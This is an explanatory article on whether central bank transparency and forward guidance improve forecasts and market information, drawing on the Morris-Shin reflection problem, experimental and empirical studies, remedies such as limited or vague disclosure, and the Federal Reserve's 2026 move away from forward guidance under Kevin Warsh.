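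Studies conflict on whether central bank transparency makes forecasts more accurate. *Central Bank Transparency, the Accuracy of Professional Forecasts, and Interest Rate Volatility* (Middeldorp, 2011) compared 24 economies and found that greater transparency made forecasts of interest rates three months ahead more accurate and interest rates less volatile. Earlier research on the Federal Reserve, which Middeldorp and Rosenkranz review, mostly finds that openness has made interest rates easier to predict.

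Lustenberger and Rossi (2020), in *Does Central Bank Transparency and Communication Affect Financial and Macroeconomic Forecasts?*, found much less benefit in a large sample of countries over a long period. Transparency had limited effects on forecast accuracy and on disagreement among forecasters, and these effects varied between countries and between the things being forecast. More communication increased both forecast errors and disagreement. In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, they reported that forward guidance, in which a central bank describes its likely future interest rates, had no effect on the accuracy of long-term bond yield forecasts or on how much those forecasts differed.

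The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Middeldorp used an index of how open each central bank was, while Lustenberger and Rossi also looked at how much central banks communicated. Central banks probably communicate more when the outlook is unclear, and forecasters make larger errors and disagree more at such times whatever the bank says. Crowding out could explain the larger errors Lustenberger and Rossi found, but it doesn't fit well with the greater disagreement, because forecasters who had given up their own research in favour of the central bank's view should disagree less.

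Middeldorp's result can be reconciled with the theory. Crowding out reduces accuracy only when the public signal is good enough to discourage private research but not good enough to make up for its loss. A central bank's information about its own interest rate three months ahead is probably good enough to make up for it. This is less clear for other subjects. In the VoxEU article, Lustenberger and Rossi also cited evidence that public information was less precise than private information under forward guidance, which Svensson would have thought unlikely.

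None of these studies measured how much research forecasters did. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues suggest that before the 2008 financial crisis, investors may have put less effort into evaluating new financial products because rating agencies had already graded them. Regulators in Europe and the United States were concerned enough about this possibility to pass rules meant to reduce reliance on ratings. But Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that people outside the laboratory rely too heavily on public information is still anecdotal.

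## How a central bank loses information when markets repeat its views

A central bank watches market prices and private forecasts to learn about the economy, but it also tries to influence them. Suppose it publishes an estimate that pay is growing at 4 per cent when the true figure is 6. Forecasters' own evidence averages 6, but if each forecaster's evidence is as precise as the bank's estimate and r = 3/4, they give their own evidence a weight of just 0.2, and their forecasts average 4.4. If the bank treats those forecasts as independent evidence, it will conclude that its estimate was nearly right.

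At a conference in 1994, the economist Paul Samuelson compared this kind of circularity to a monkey that sees a mirror for the first time and reacts to the animal in it. *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2018) calls it the reflection problem. It harms people who rely on prices for information, including the central bank. The problem can therefore arise even if agreement benefits those who agree, so objections to the zero-sum payoff in the 2002 game don't rule it out.

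### Steering expectations and learning from them

Central banks talk a lot because they directly control so little. They set an overnight interest rate, which matters to few businesses or households. In his speech *Central bank communication as an instrument of monetary policy*, Jens Weidmann, then president of the Bundesbank, pointed out that decisions about saving and investment depend on five-year or ten-year rates. Those longer rates depend largely on where investors expect the overnight rate to go, so a central bank has much more influence if it can change those expectations.

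In 2004 Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, named two benefits of regular disclosure: markets would price assets more efficiently, and investors' expectations would move closer to the central bank's own. In *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* (2005), Morris and Shin argued that the second effect might prevent the first, because investors who adopt the bank's outlook put less of their own knowledge into prices.

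The argument draws on Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay about knowledge scattered across a society. A shopkeeper can't forecast the economy as well as a central bank, but she knows more about her own customers, and prices combine what millions of people like her know. The Romers found that Fed staff forecast better than their commercial rivals, but a central bank that knows more than any one person can still know much less than everyone together.

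Morris and Shin applied this reasoning to well-anchored inflation expectations, meaning long-term forecasts that don't respond to recent inflation. Several countries with inflation targets, including Britain, Canada and Sweden, had reached this point with forecasts six to ten years ahead. Central banks regard this as a success because anchored expectations make inflation easier to control, but they can learn almost nothing from such expectations about changes in the economy.

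### Two sceptical economists

The Brookings Institution published the 2005 paper with comments by Christopher Sims and Benjamin Friedman, neither of whom thought it made a good case against openness in monetary policy. Sims separated what a central bank says about its own actions from what it says about the private economy. A central bank has to set policy, so its only choice is whether to explain that policy or leave people to guess it. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, added in the discussion that the public could hardly forecast the Fed's behaviour better than the Fed itself. But he conceded that a central bank can't easily describe its plans without revealing how it sees the economy.

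Sims also welcomed a general price level that carries little news. Relative prices, such as the price of bread relative to shoes, guide what people buy and produce. If people don't have to guess overall inflation, they can read relative prices more easily and have more reason to study conditions in their own markets. On this view, a stable price level encourages the research that Morris and Shin worried about losing.

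Friedman imagined a market in which investors guess which plots of land in a town will gain value, while a rich developer may buy some of the plots and build on them. Unlike in Keynes's newspaper competition, where only opinion matters, the developer can carry out her plans, so what she says about them should outweigh other people's opinions. Similarly, if a central bank can deliver 2 per cent inflation and says that it will, its statement should outweigh private opinions about long-run inflation.

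He accepted that the bank then learns nothing from those opinions, but thought the loss was familiar. A bank that fixes an interest rate can't learn anything from the level of that rate either. Secrecy wouldn't recover the information, because if the bank hid its inflation target, people's long-run expectations would mostly reflect their guesses about the target.

The economist Edmund Phelps was more sympathetic to Morris and Shin. In the late 1990s, American inflation tended downward during a boom, which helped persuade him that the economy could temporarily sustain lower unemployment. He argued that a credible inflation target would have removed that evidence. Sims replied that the Fed would have needed surprisingly easy policy to keep inflation up at its target, and that this would have been just as informative. His reply seems right but incomplete, because the Fed would first have had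 to discover that easier policy was needed. If expectations no longer helped it do so, it might have had to wait for inflation itself to fall below target.

These comments leave the argument strongest for subjects a central bank doesn't control. Sims himself agreed that a central bank that published a projected path for house prices could push them in the wrong direction, at least for a while, as Morris and Shin described.

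### Setting policy by watching the market

The problem gets worse when a central bank promises to follow the market. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), Bernanke and Woodford examined the idea of targeting private inflation forecasts from surveys or asset prices. In the strictest version, the bank would adjust policy until the forecast matched its inflation target.

Suppose a central bank tried to keep private inflation forecasts on target and always succeeded. The forecasts would be the same every day, whatever forecasters knew about the economy, so the bank couldn't learn from them which policy to choose. But if the bank couldn't choose the right policy, forecasters would have no reason to expect inflation to be on target. Bernanke and Woodford found that strict targeting of this kind is typically incompatible with any equilibrium in which people form expectations rationally.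 Looser rules based on forecasts are particularly prone to allowing more than one equilibrium. They concluded that private forecasts may be useful to a central bank, but that it must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy.

Morris and Shin study a bank that relies on the market only in part. Each trader sees a private signal of precision β and a public signal, y, of precision α. The bank has its own data, q, such as an unpublished survey, with precision γ. It wants its interest rate to match the state, θ, and follows the rule

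interest rate = λā + (1 − λ)q

where ā is the traders' average action and λ (lambda) is the weight on the market. A trader puts weight w on matching the bank's interest rate and 1 − w on matching the state. Her best action is therefore

a_i = wλE_i(ā) + (1 − wλ)E_i(θ)

Traders in this model have no direct interest in matching one another. But each wants to match the bank, which partly follows the average trader, so each has to guess what the others will do. The rule is the same as in the 2002 game, with wλ in place of r, and the weight on private information is

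k = β(1 − wλ)/(α + β(1 − wλ))

The more the bank listens to traders, the less they draw on what they know themselves. (One sentence of the paper has the market signal becoming less informative as k rises, but the formulas imply the opposite.)

Morris and Shin solve the case where w = α = γ = 1 and β = 2. The table adds other values of λ, using the same formulas.

| Weight on the market (λ) | Traders' private weight (k) | Bank's mean squared error |
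|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.63 (best with commitment) | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.71 (outcome without commitment) | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Close to 1 | Close to 0 | Close to 1.00 |

At λ = 0, traders give their information the weight its accuracy warrants, but the bank ignores the traders. As λ approaches 1, the bank relies on them almost entirely, but they do little more than repeat the public signal. The best policy is between these two extremes, which are equally bad here because the public signal and the bank's own data have the same precision.

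A bank that can commit to a rule puts a weight of λ = 0.63 on the market, knowing how traders will respond. But once traders have acted with k = 0.42, the bank would do better to raise the weight to 0.75, because their private information is already in the average. If traders expect the bank to raise it, they rely less on their own information from the start, and the two sides settle at λ = 0.71 and k = 0.36.

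In this example, being able to commit lowers the bank's error only from 0.29 to 0.27. If traders had kept giving their private signals a weight of two thirds however closely the bank followed them, the bank would have put a weight of 0.9 on the market and its error would have been 0.10. Most of the loss comes from the traders' response, which a bank faces even when it can commit.

More precise public information can also help or harm this bank. For a given λ, the part of its squared error that comes through the market is

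λ²α/(α + β(1 − wλ))²

The error in the bank's interest rate is largest when α = β(1 − wλ), where traders weight the two signals equally. When α is below that point, a more precise public signal makes the rate less accurate, and when α is above it, more accurate. Morris and Shin wrote in 2005 that better public information always makes the average action less informative. That is true for an observer who can remove the public signal from the average, but not for one who uses the average itself as an estimate.

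### Subtracting the public signal

An observer who knows y and k can recover θ from the average action, kθ + (1 − k)y, by subtracting (1 − k)y and dividing by k. In the pay example, the central bank would subtract 0.8 × 4 from the average forecast of 4.4 and divide the remaining 1.2 by 0.2 to get the true figure of 6.

Morris and Shin concede this. In the case they solve, a bank that could include the public signal in its rule would give the market a weight of about 1.5 and the public signal a weight of about −0.5. Traders would then expect the interest rate to be almost exactly θ. They would have no reason to rely on the public signal more than its accuracy warranted, and k would return to two thirds. The bank would still have to give its own data some weight, though possibly a tiny one, because otherwise the traders' actions would be indeterminate.

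They don't think a real central bank could do this, because they interpret y as a fashionable story about the market, which may come and go too quickly for a policy rule to take account of it. That is plausible for market stories, which have no official text or agreed date, but much less so for the bank's own announcements, which it has on file. The bank knows what it has said, unlike Samuelson's monkey, which fails to recognize its reflection because it doesn't know what it looks like.

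But even a bank that knows exactly what it said can lose information if it measures the average action imperfectly. Suppose its measure contains an error of variance s². When it divides by k to recover θ, it magnifies the error too, and the variance of the final error is

s²/k²

In the pay example, the wish to match others lowers k from 0.5 to 0.2, which multiplies the error variance by 6.25. If the bank's measure of the average is typically off by 0.1 percentage points, its estimate of θ is typically off by 0.2 points when k is 0.5 and by 0.5 points when k is 0.2. If k falls to zero, the bank can learn nothing about θ from the average, however carefully it measures.

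In financial markets, s² includes the effects of investors' appetite for risk and of how easily they can sell a bond, as well as errors in recording prices. The bank can't cleanly separate these two influences on the yield from investors' beliefs about the economy, and they matter more when investors' private knowledge has only a small effect on the price.

Morris and Shin model this limit in their 2005 paper. The state changes by a random amount each period, and the central bank sees a noisy measure of the previous period's average action. They compare a bank that keeps its estimates to itself with one that publishes them. When the bank is silent, the average action reveals the state, so each new observation has precision γ. A bank that publishes knows what it said and subtracts it perfectly, but each new observation still has a precision of only γk².

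For r = 0.85 and β = 1, with measurement noise of variance 0.1, publication lowers the long-run precision of the bank's estimate from 0.92 to 0.51. With noise of variance 0.01, precision falls from 0.99 to 0.77. The loss is larger when people want to match others, but it occurs even when they don't. If r = 0 and the noise has variance 0.1, publication still lowers precision from 0.92 to 0.80, because people who care only about accuracy also give some weight to a good public estimate.

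The loss is partly a result of the bank's own competence, because when the bank improves its estimate, people rely on it more and the bank learns less from their next actions. Everyone else, however, knows more. In the example where the public signal has precision 0.51, each person has that signal in addition to her own, which has precision 1. Morris and Shin left the comparison between the public's gain and the bank's loss to later research.

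Subtraction also requires the bank to know k, which nobody announces. Suppose it assumes that forecasters behave as they do in equilibrium at r = 3/4, with k = 0.2, but they give their private evidence a weight of 0.34, as the students in Strasbourg did. With a published figure of 4 and a true figure of 6, the average forecast is 4.68. The bank subtracts too much and concludes that pay is growing at 7.4 per cent. If the true weight is lower than the bank assumes, it subtracts too little and some of its announcement remains in its estimate.

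### Signs of reflection in market prices

In 2005 Morris and Shin argued that central banks' information had deteriorated, but called their case "conjectural and speculative". Some of their best evidence concerned how strongly markets react to a number once they know the central bank is watching it.

In October 1979 the Federal Reserve began to put more emphasis on the growth of the money stock. It published an estimate of the stock every Friday at 4.10 in the afternoon. The economist V. Vance Roley measured how much the yield on three-month Treasury bills moved between 3.30 and 5.00 on those days. From 1977 to September 1979 the variance of the change was 0.0016. Over the next three years it was 0.0536, more than thirty times as large. A typical movement rose from about 0.04 of a percentage point to about 0.23.

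Morris and Shin suggested that traders were reacting to one another as well as to the money figure, and that its size mattered less than the fact that it was common knowledge. Sims had a simpler explanation. If the Fed is trying to control the money stock, a surprising money figure is real news about future interest rates, so bond prices ought to move. He saw no evidence that they moved too far. Interest rates also became generally less stable under the new policy, because the demand for money is volatile.

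To show that yields overreacted, one would have to find that they tended to reverse after the announcement, or that they moved more than the figure's value as a guide to later policy could justify. Even that wouldn't show that the Fed had lost information. The figures are good evidence that official attention can make a statistic important to markets, but they don't show what traders did with their private knowledge.

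A comparison of two employment surveys comes a little closer. The economist George Perry found that the American survey of households and the survey of business payrolls tracked the labour market about equally well, and that a simple average of the two also did well. Bond traders nonetheless react far more to the payroll survey. Morris and Shin attribute this largely to traders knowing that the Fed gives the payroll figures more weight. Again, a trader forecasting the Fed is right to watch what the Fed watches, whatever other traders do. But if the Fed then used bond yields as a separate check on the labour market, those yields would partly reflect its own choice of survey.

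They also mention forecasting failures. In August 2005 the Bank of England widened the range of uncertainty around its estimates of current growth, after the figures for early that year were revised sharply down. Central banks' longer-range output forecasts had also performed poorly, as the Fed's record already showed. Sims pointed out that the Bank itself linked the revisions to the difficulty of measuring output in services. He added that the Fed's forecasts had improved significantly at horizons of up to about a year, and that their deterioration at two years was far from statistically significant. The economist Charles Goodhart noted that if a central bank acts on its forecast, the forecast and the outcome need not be correlated. Forecast errors are therefore poor evidence that markets are repeating a central bank's views, though markets may still be doing so.

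A later example involves inflation swaps, which central banks use to gauge investors' inflation expectations. One side, perhaps a pension fund worried about inflation, makes fixed payments, and the other pays an amount that depends on actual inflation. The fixed rate is therefore a rough measure of expected inflation. In a 2017 speech at an ECB conference, "Are there limits to communication? Can central banks talk too much?", Shin, by then at the Bank for International Settlements, noted that the inflation swap rate had begun to move in lockstep with the yield on ordinary bonds, especially after 2014.

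Morris and Shin suggest that forward guidance may be part of the reason. If traders know that a fall in the swap rate will lead to easier monetary policy, they buy bonds as soon as it falls, and bond yields fall too. The central bank might not have to act. An official who then took the lower yields as separate confirmation that the economy was weak would be counting the same evidence twice.

They also describe how falling bond yields may have made the fixed payments from inflation swaps more attractive to investors who wanted something like a bond. More investors would then have offered protection against inflation, pushing the swap rate down even if nobody's inflation expectations had changed. That would make the swap rate a worse measure of expectations, but not necessarily because of central bank statements. Bad economic news is a more ordinary explanation. Oil prices fell sharply from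 mid-2014, and bad news about growth and inflation should lower both bond yields and expected inflation. Co-movement alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### When forward guidance makes bonds more sensitive to news

The most detailed evidence comes from *Can more public information raise uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019), a study of forward guidance by economists at the European Central Bank and the Banque de France. They examined how two-year government bond yields responded to 4,919 surprises in economic data, measured as the differences between published figures, such as unemployment and retail sales, and what markets had expected. The data covered seven countries between 2000 and 2016, at times when the central bank's interest rate was at or below 1 per cent. The researchers measured the change in yields from an hour before each release to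 an hour after it.

Guidance should make yields less sensitive to such news. If investors know the central bank won't change its rate for two years, a strong employment report gives them little reason to sell two-year bonds. The researchers compared four kinds of guidance with no guidance. The yield responses below are in hundredths of a percentage point, for a surprise of typical size.

| Guidance | Response of two-year yields |
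|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Open-ended, such as low rates "for an extended period" | 0.49 |
| Tied to economic conditions, such as an unemployment threshold | 0.10 |
| Tied to a date more than 18 months away | 0.13 |
| Tied to a date up to 18 months away | 0.94 |

Open-ended guidance made no significant difference to how strongly bond prices responded to other news. Guidance tied to economic conditions or to a distant date removed most of that response, but guidance tied to a nearer date roughly doubled it, even though the central bank had told investors more about future interest rates.

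The results for professional forecasters were less striking. Guidance with a distant date halved their disagreement about short-term interest rates three months ahead, but guidance with a nearer date had no statistically significant effect. Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019) reported in *How to signal the future path of interest rates?* that guidance with a nearer date seemed, if anything, to increase disagreement slightly in forecasts for one year ahead.

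Their explanation is that investors also learn from prices. In their model, each investor has a private signal about the economy, sees the public news and observes the bond price imperfectly. Guidance weakens the link between the economy and future interest rates. This directly reduces uncertainty about those rates, but it also makes each investor's private signal less useful for predicting them. Investors then act less on their private signals, so the price reveals less, and everyone turns to public news instead. Unlike in the Morris-Shin game, nobody in this model wants to match anyone else.

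One of their numerical examples shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. If guidance reduces the response of future interest rates to the economy from 3.4 to 2.2, the variance of future rates falls from about 12 to 5 for an investor with no signals. But for an investor who uses all her signals, including the price, the remaining variance rises from about 1.2 to 1.75. The response of bond prices to public news more than doubles. If guidance is strong enough to cut the response of future interest rates to 0.5, the price reveals very little, but investors hardly need it because the remaining variance is only about 0.1.

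The model fits the odd result, but so do other explanations. Announcing a date nine months away may lead investors to expect a rate rise soon afterwards. Each employment report would then affect their view of when and how fast rates will rise, whereas at other times a rise may have seemed too distant for one report to matter. This would make yields more sensitive to news even if prices still reflected everything investors knew.

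The comparison also depends on very few central banks. Near-dated guidance came from Canada, the euro area and Sweden, and most observations of distant-dated guidance came from the United States. Ehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the kind of guidance from the effect of the country that used it. They found no significant difference in the size of economic surprises between the two kinds of guidance. But when they extended the data to 2018, near-dated guidance no longer made yields more sensitive if the central bank was also buying assets. They can account for this by adding asset purchases to their model, though the purchases might equally have convinced investors that rates would stay low.

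In a published comment, Campbell (2019) also urged caution about the finding on near-dated guidance, although he thought the theory deserved attention. He conjectured that, in standard models of monetary policy, prices that combine people's information imperfectly may make people better off.

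## How central banks can limit overreaction to what they publish

A central bank that fears an overreaction can choose how accurate an announcement should be, how many people should receive it, how often to make one and which subjects to cover. In the 2002 model, the bank can choose only the accuracy, and its best policy is to publish either the most precise figure available or nothing. In theory, a central bank can do better by using the other choices too.

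### Telling only some people

In *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, Cornand and Heinemann (2006) extended the Morris-Shin game by letting the public signal, y, reach only a share P of the population. Everyone knows P, and people who don't receive y rely on their private signals alone.

The actions of the people left out average θ, because their private errors cancel. Recipients put weight k on their private signals and 1 − k on y, so the average action of the whole population is

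ā = [1 − P(1 − k)]θ + P(1 − k)y

When a recipient works out her best response to this average, r appears only in the product rP. Solving for k as before gives

k = β(1 − rP)/(α + β(1 − rP))

This is the original formula with rP in place of r. A recipient still wants to match everyone, but she knows that some of them have not seen the announcement, so she can infer less from it about what they will do. With r = 3/4 and equally precise signals, she gives the announcement a weight of 0.8 if everybody has it and 0.62 if only half do.

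An announcement can be worse than silence only if recipients act on a coordination motive above one half. Telling half the population or fewer is therefore always better than telling nobody. Beyond that there is a trade-off. Each new recipient gains some information, but her presence makes all the other recipients lean on the announcement more heavily. Welfare is highest at

P* = (α + β)/(3rβ)

or at P = 1 if the formula gives a number above 1. When P* is below 1, recipients give the announcement exactly one and a half times the weight its accuracy warrants. The table uses β = 1 and r = 3/4 again, so welfare with no announcement is −1.

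| Public precision (α) | Best share to inform (P*) | Welfare if everyone is informed | Welfare if the best share is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.50 | −1.33 | −0.96 |
| 1/4 | 0.56 | −1.25 | −0.92 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | −1.00 | −0.83 |
| 1 | 0.89 | −0.68 | −0.67 |
| 5/4 | 1.00 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

At α = 1/2, telling everyone is no better than telling no one, but telling two thirds of the public raises welfare to −0.83. Making the announcement less precise can't achieve this. If the central bank cut the announcement's precision to 1/4 and still told everyone, welfare would fall to −1.25, because people overuse a poor signal even more than a fair one. Cornand and Heinemann conclude that a central bank should always release the most precise information it has, though sometimes to only part of the public. The published version, Cornand and Heinemann (2008), keeps this conclusion.

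The advice to restrict the audience applies when α/β, the precision of the announcement relative to that of a private signal, is below 3r − 1. This condition covers some announcements that are more precise than private signals, the case Svensson considered realistic for a central bank. An announcement at least twice as precise as a private signal should go to everyone, whatever r is. But restricting the audience may improve welfare only slightly. With equal precision, leaving out a ninth of the population at r = 3/4 improves welfare by about 0.01, while at r = 0.9 the best policy leaves out a quarter and improves it by 0.11.

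### Fairness and leaks

The average also hides a large transfer from people who miss the announcement to people who receive it. When α = 1/2 and payoffs include what people win or lose by matching, everyone can expect −0.25 if there is no announcement. If two thirds of the population get the announcement, the average rises only to −0.21, but a recipient can expect 0.04 and someone left out can expect −0.71. The people left out do worse because they are now further from everyone else than the recipients are, and in this game one person's gain from matching is another's loss. They are no further from the truth than before.

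A new lottery for each announcement would spread these losses around, but the channels a central bank could use in practice don't choose recipients at random. In their working paper, Cornand and Heinemann suggest briefing a few journalists, giving speeches without publishing the text, talking to a small number of banks, releasing information at irregular times and hiding it on the internet. In their VoxEU article, *Can central banks talk too much*, they also suggest charging a price that some people won't pay, as the Bank of France does for certain regional and sectoral data. They concede that a democratic central bank can't withhold its most important information from parts of the public.

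*Interest Rate Signals and Central Bank Transparency* raises the same difficulty on practical grounds, because central banks take great pains not to favour some recipients over others. On that view, partial transparency must mean releasing part of the information to everybody.

Cornand and Heinemann think recipients mostly won't pass the news on, because a trader who shares an announcement gives up her advantage in predicting the market. They prove that no recipient would want the news to reach everyone. A trader who would gain from spreading it would also have reason to distort it, so others should trust her version less than an official one. Cornand and Heinemann even expect banks with close ties to the central bank to lobby for a smaller audience than is best for society.

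It is reasonable to expect traders to keep the information to themselves, but journalists, who are among the recipients Cornand and Heinemann propose, make their living by spreading news. Prices can also reveal the information. Cornand and Heinemann answer that speculators have already acted by the time this happens, which seems fair for a single burst of trading but less so for a firm setting its prices a month later.

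### Being vague with everyone

A central bank could limit overreaction by speaking to everybody in terms that each listener interprets a little differently. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, model this by adding a separate personal error to the public signal each person receives. Someone who hears an ambiguous statement can't be sure what other people took from it, so the statement is less useful for predicting what they will do.

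In the model, a statement that each person misreads in their own way works exactly as well as a clear statement to a limited audience, and it treats everyone alike. In the example with α = 1/2, personal errors with a variance of 1.5 raise welfare to −0.83, the same level as telling two thirds of the population clearly. The errors have to differ from person to person, because a shared error of the same size would lower welfare to −1.21.

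Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987, joked that he had "learned to mumble with great incoherence". Baeriswyl and Cornand see some sense in this. They prefer vague statements to statements released to a restricted audience, because vagueness is fairer and harder for the media to undo. They suggest that a bank could even be vague about numbers, by widening the band of uncertainty around its inflation forecast. That example is doubtful, because everyone can still see the middle of a wider band. News services could also undermine a vague speech if most trading desks read the same summary of it, because the desks would then share one error in interpretation instead of making separate ones.

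Baeriswyl and Cornand compared the two remedies in an experiment in Strasbourg in January 2011, with 126 participants in groups of seven. Each group played 15 rounds under each kind of disclosure, with r = 0.85. In each round under limited publicity, the software withheld the common signal from two randomly chosen players, who had to play their private signals. Under vagueness, all seven players received the common signal with a separate error added for each player. In twelve groups the common and private signals had equally large errors, and in the other six the common signal had larger errors. The table gives the average weight on the common signal across all seven players.

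| Disclosure | Equal signals: predicted | Equal signals: observed | Poorer common signal: predicted | Poorer common signal: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, to all seven | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Clear, to five of seven | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Vague, to all seven | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Both remedies lowered the average weight on the common signal by a similar amount, as the theory predicts. But limited publicity did so only because two of the seven players had no common signal to react to, not because the other five relied on it less, which was the reason Cornand and Heinemann gave. In the groups with equal signals, the five recipients should have cut their weight on the common signal from 0.87 to 0.70 when they knew that two players lacked it. They used 0.68 when everyone had it and 0.67 when two did not. Players who relied heavily on the common signal in one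 treatment also did so in the other, which suggests that they paid little attention to how many people had seen it.

If people behave this way, the case for a limited audience largely disappears. When recipients' weights don't depend on P, each additional recipient changes welfare by the same amount, so the best policy is to tell everyone or no one. By the 2002 measure of welfare, the players with equal signals were better off with the common signal, so everyone should have received it. In the groups with the poorer signal, recipients' average weight of 0.70 took them further from the truth than their private signals alone would have, so the best policy was to tell no one.

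The result for vagueness is also uncertain, because players may have been splitting the difference between two numbers they didn't know how to compare. Their most common choice in that treatment was the exact midpoint between the two signals, which matched the predicted weight in the twelve groups with equal signals. When the prediction fell to 0.43 in the other groups, players chose the midpoint even more often. The abstract of the published article, Baeriswyl and Cornand (2014), is less favorable than the draft and reports that both methods reduce overreaction by less than theory predicts.

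Players also earned less under both remedies. In the groups with equal signals, they averaged 306 points a round when everyone received a clear signal, 180 when the signal was vague and 171 when two players did not receive it. The experiment's payoff was simpler than the 2002 game's, and it made agreement benefit the group as well as the individual. Baeriswyl and Cornand note that clear disclosure to everyone is the best policy with such a payoff. The same conclusion would apply to real announcements if agreement has social value outside the laboratory.

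### Publishing less often

The model gives some support to Australia's switch from monthly to quarterly trade figures, one of Morris and Shin's examples. Suppose trade conditions stay the same throughout a quarter, each month's figure has a precision of 1/4 and an independent error, and people act every month with β = 1 and r = 3/4. With monthly publication, public precision rises from 1/4 to 1/2 to 3/4, and welfare in the three months is −1.25, −1 and −0.81. With a single figure at the end of the quarter, welfare is −1, −1 and −0.81.

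So the whole benefit of waiting comes in the first month, when people would have overreacted to one noisy number. That benefit could easily disappear. If r were one half or less, the early figures would help, and if trade conditions changed during the quarter, people would go two months without hearing about it. Quarterly publication also makes each release a bigger event, an effect the model doesn't include.

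Britain's earnings index is a harder case. The model recommends withdrawing a figure once everyone knows it is bad, as the Office for National Statistics eventually did. But every rule for choosing an audience or a timetable depends on α, the precision of the public signal, and the office badly misjudged α when it introduced the revised index in October 1998.

A more modest remedy would have been to publish how many businesses each part of the index was based on. A reader who knew that five firms represented all of private health and social work could have given that figure less weight. This would have helped with the mistake people actually made, though it wouldn't eliminate the overreaction in the Morris-Shin model.

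### Explaining an interest-rate decision

A central bank always reveals some information, because everyone sees the interest rate it sets. Walsh (2007), in *Optimal Economic Transparency*, asks how much more it should disclose. In this model, firms set prices without knowing current demand or costs across the economy. If the central bank raises its rate, they can't tell whether it is responding to strong demand or to rising costs. Some will suspect rising costs and raise their prices, even if the bank was responding only to demand.

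If the central bank announces its target for output, firms can work out its views on demand and costs separately, but its mistakes about costs then affect prices as well. Like Cornand and Heinemann, Walsh lets the announcement reach a share P of firms and looks for the share that minimizes a loss based on how much inflation and output fluctuate.

With Walsh's baseline numbers, the best share is 0.725. It rises to 0.825 if disturbances to demand are long-lasting, because the bank's ability to offset them without confusing anyone then matters more. It falls to 0.5 if disturbances to costs are long-lasting, because news about them changes the future inflation that firms expect, so the bank's errors do more damage.

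The differences in loss are small. In the baseline case, making announcements to every firm lowers the loss from 7.78 to 7.60, but only if the bank also adjusts how it sets interest rates. If it makes announcements but sets rates as before, the loss rises to 8.16. When disturbances to costs are long-lasting, the loss is slightly lower if the bank tells no firms (11.04) than if it tells them all (11.13). A central bank would need to know a lot about its economy to choose the right share of firms to inform from results like these.

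Walsh (2008), in *Announcements and the Role of Policy Guidance*, finds in a related model that more accurate central bank information always raises welfare, but publishing more of it may not. The debate over Morris and Shin often blurs this distinction. Most central banks are deciding whether to publish another forecast, and Svensson's defence of accuracy doesn't settle that. Walsh also points out that published forecasts let the public judge a central bank by what it knew when it acted. Without them, people have to judge by results, so some good central bankers are punished for bad luck while others are rewarded for good luck.

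### The Federal Reserve's change of policy in 2026

The Federal Reserve began to say less in June 2026, at its first rate-setting meeting under a new chair, Kevin Warsh. Its statement after the meeting had 132 words, down from 341 in April, and contained no hint of what the Fed might do next (Rugaber, 2026, *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's decision to drop forward guidance*, Associated Press). Warsh also declined to submit a projection for the "dot plot", a quarterly chart of where each Fed official expects interest rates to go.

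Warsh also announced five task forces, on communications, the Fed's balance sheet, its economic data, its frameworks for analysing inflation, and the effect of AI on productivity and jobs. He said the communications group would consider changes to the quarterly projections and look at other recent practices, including press conferences. Ben Bernanke introduced press conferences as chair, and Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, extended them to every meeting.

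Warsh told senators at his confirmation hearing, "I don't believe in forward guidance". The Clark Center's *The Fed's New Approach* quotes his reasons. He thinks markets work less well when traders focus on how the Fed will react to news rather than on what the news reveals about the economy. He also considers market prices probably the most important source of information for central bankers, and says the Fed loses that information when markets are only "reflecting back what we've said".

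This is the reflection problem, described with nearly the same image that Morris and Shin used. Their 2002 argument is about a different problem, in which people make worse decisions because they want to match one another. Warsh's complaint is that the Fed learns less, which could be true even if traders had no such wish and were better off with the guidance.

In any case, the 2002 paper would be awkward to cite in support of dropping forward guidance. Morris and Shin thought central bankers knew their own intentions very well, which makes intentions a good subject for them to talk about. A defence of Warsh's policy would have to argue that a rate projected for next year is mostly a forecast of the economy, and that the Fed's forecasts have been poor. Hoffman (2026) makes this argument in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, writing in September that Warsh was probably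 right to find the dot plot more trouble than it was worth.

Most of the finance economists polled by the Clark Center doubted that saying much less would measurably improve financial markets during Warsh's four-year term. Weighted by confidence, 56 per cent disagreed that it would, 12 per cent agreed and 31 per cent were uncertain. Stefan Nagel, who was uncertain, thought saying less might make markets more volatile but would remove a source of confusion, since some recent guidance had misled people. Douglas Diamond said that guidance hadn't worked well in the 2020s and was most useful when interest rates were near zero.

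Loretta Mester's objection bears most directly on Warsh's own aim. She argued that unless the Fed explains how it would respond to different economic conditions, it won't be able to infer the market's view of the economy. Suppose the two-year bond yield rises after a strong employment report. Traders may expect more inflation, or they may have decided that the new chair is tougher than they thought. If the Fed has told them how it would respond to inflation, it can attribute most of the rise to their view of the economy. If it hasn't, the yield also reflects their guesses about the Fed. Benjamin Friedman made much the same argument to Morris and Shin in 2005 about hiding an inflation target.

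David Andolfatto, a former economist at the St. Louis Fed, took a position between the two. He told Rugaber that he agreed with dropping forward guidance, which events such as a war can easily overturn, but that Warsh needed to replace it with a plan for responding to such events. Such a plan would also meet Mester's objection, but it would be hard to distinguish from forward guidance, as the Clark Center points out.

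Traders and forecasters still want to know what the Fed will do, and they can turn to other sources. George Pearkes of Bespoke Investment Group predicted in June that the 18 other members of the rate-setting committee would gain influence because markets would study their speeches more closely. Investment Officer (2026), a publication for professional investors, later reported that forecasters were turning to other policymakers and veteran Fed watchers considered the dot plot more important than ever.

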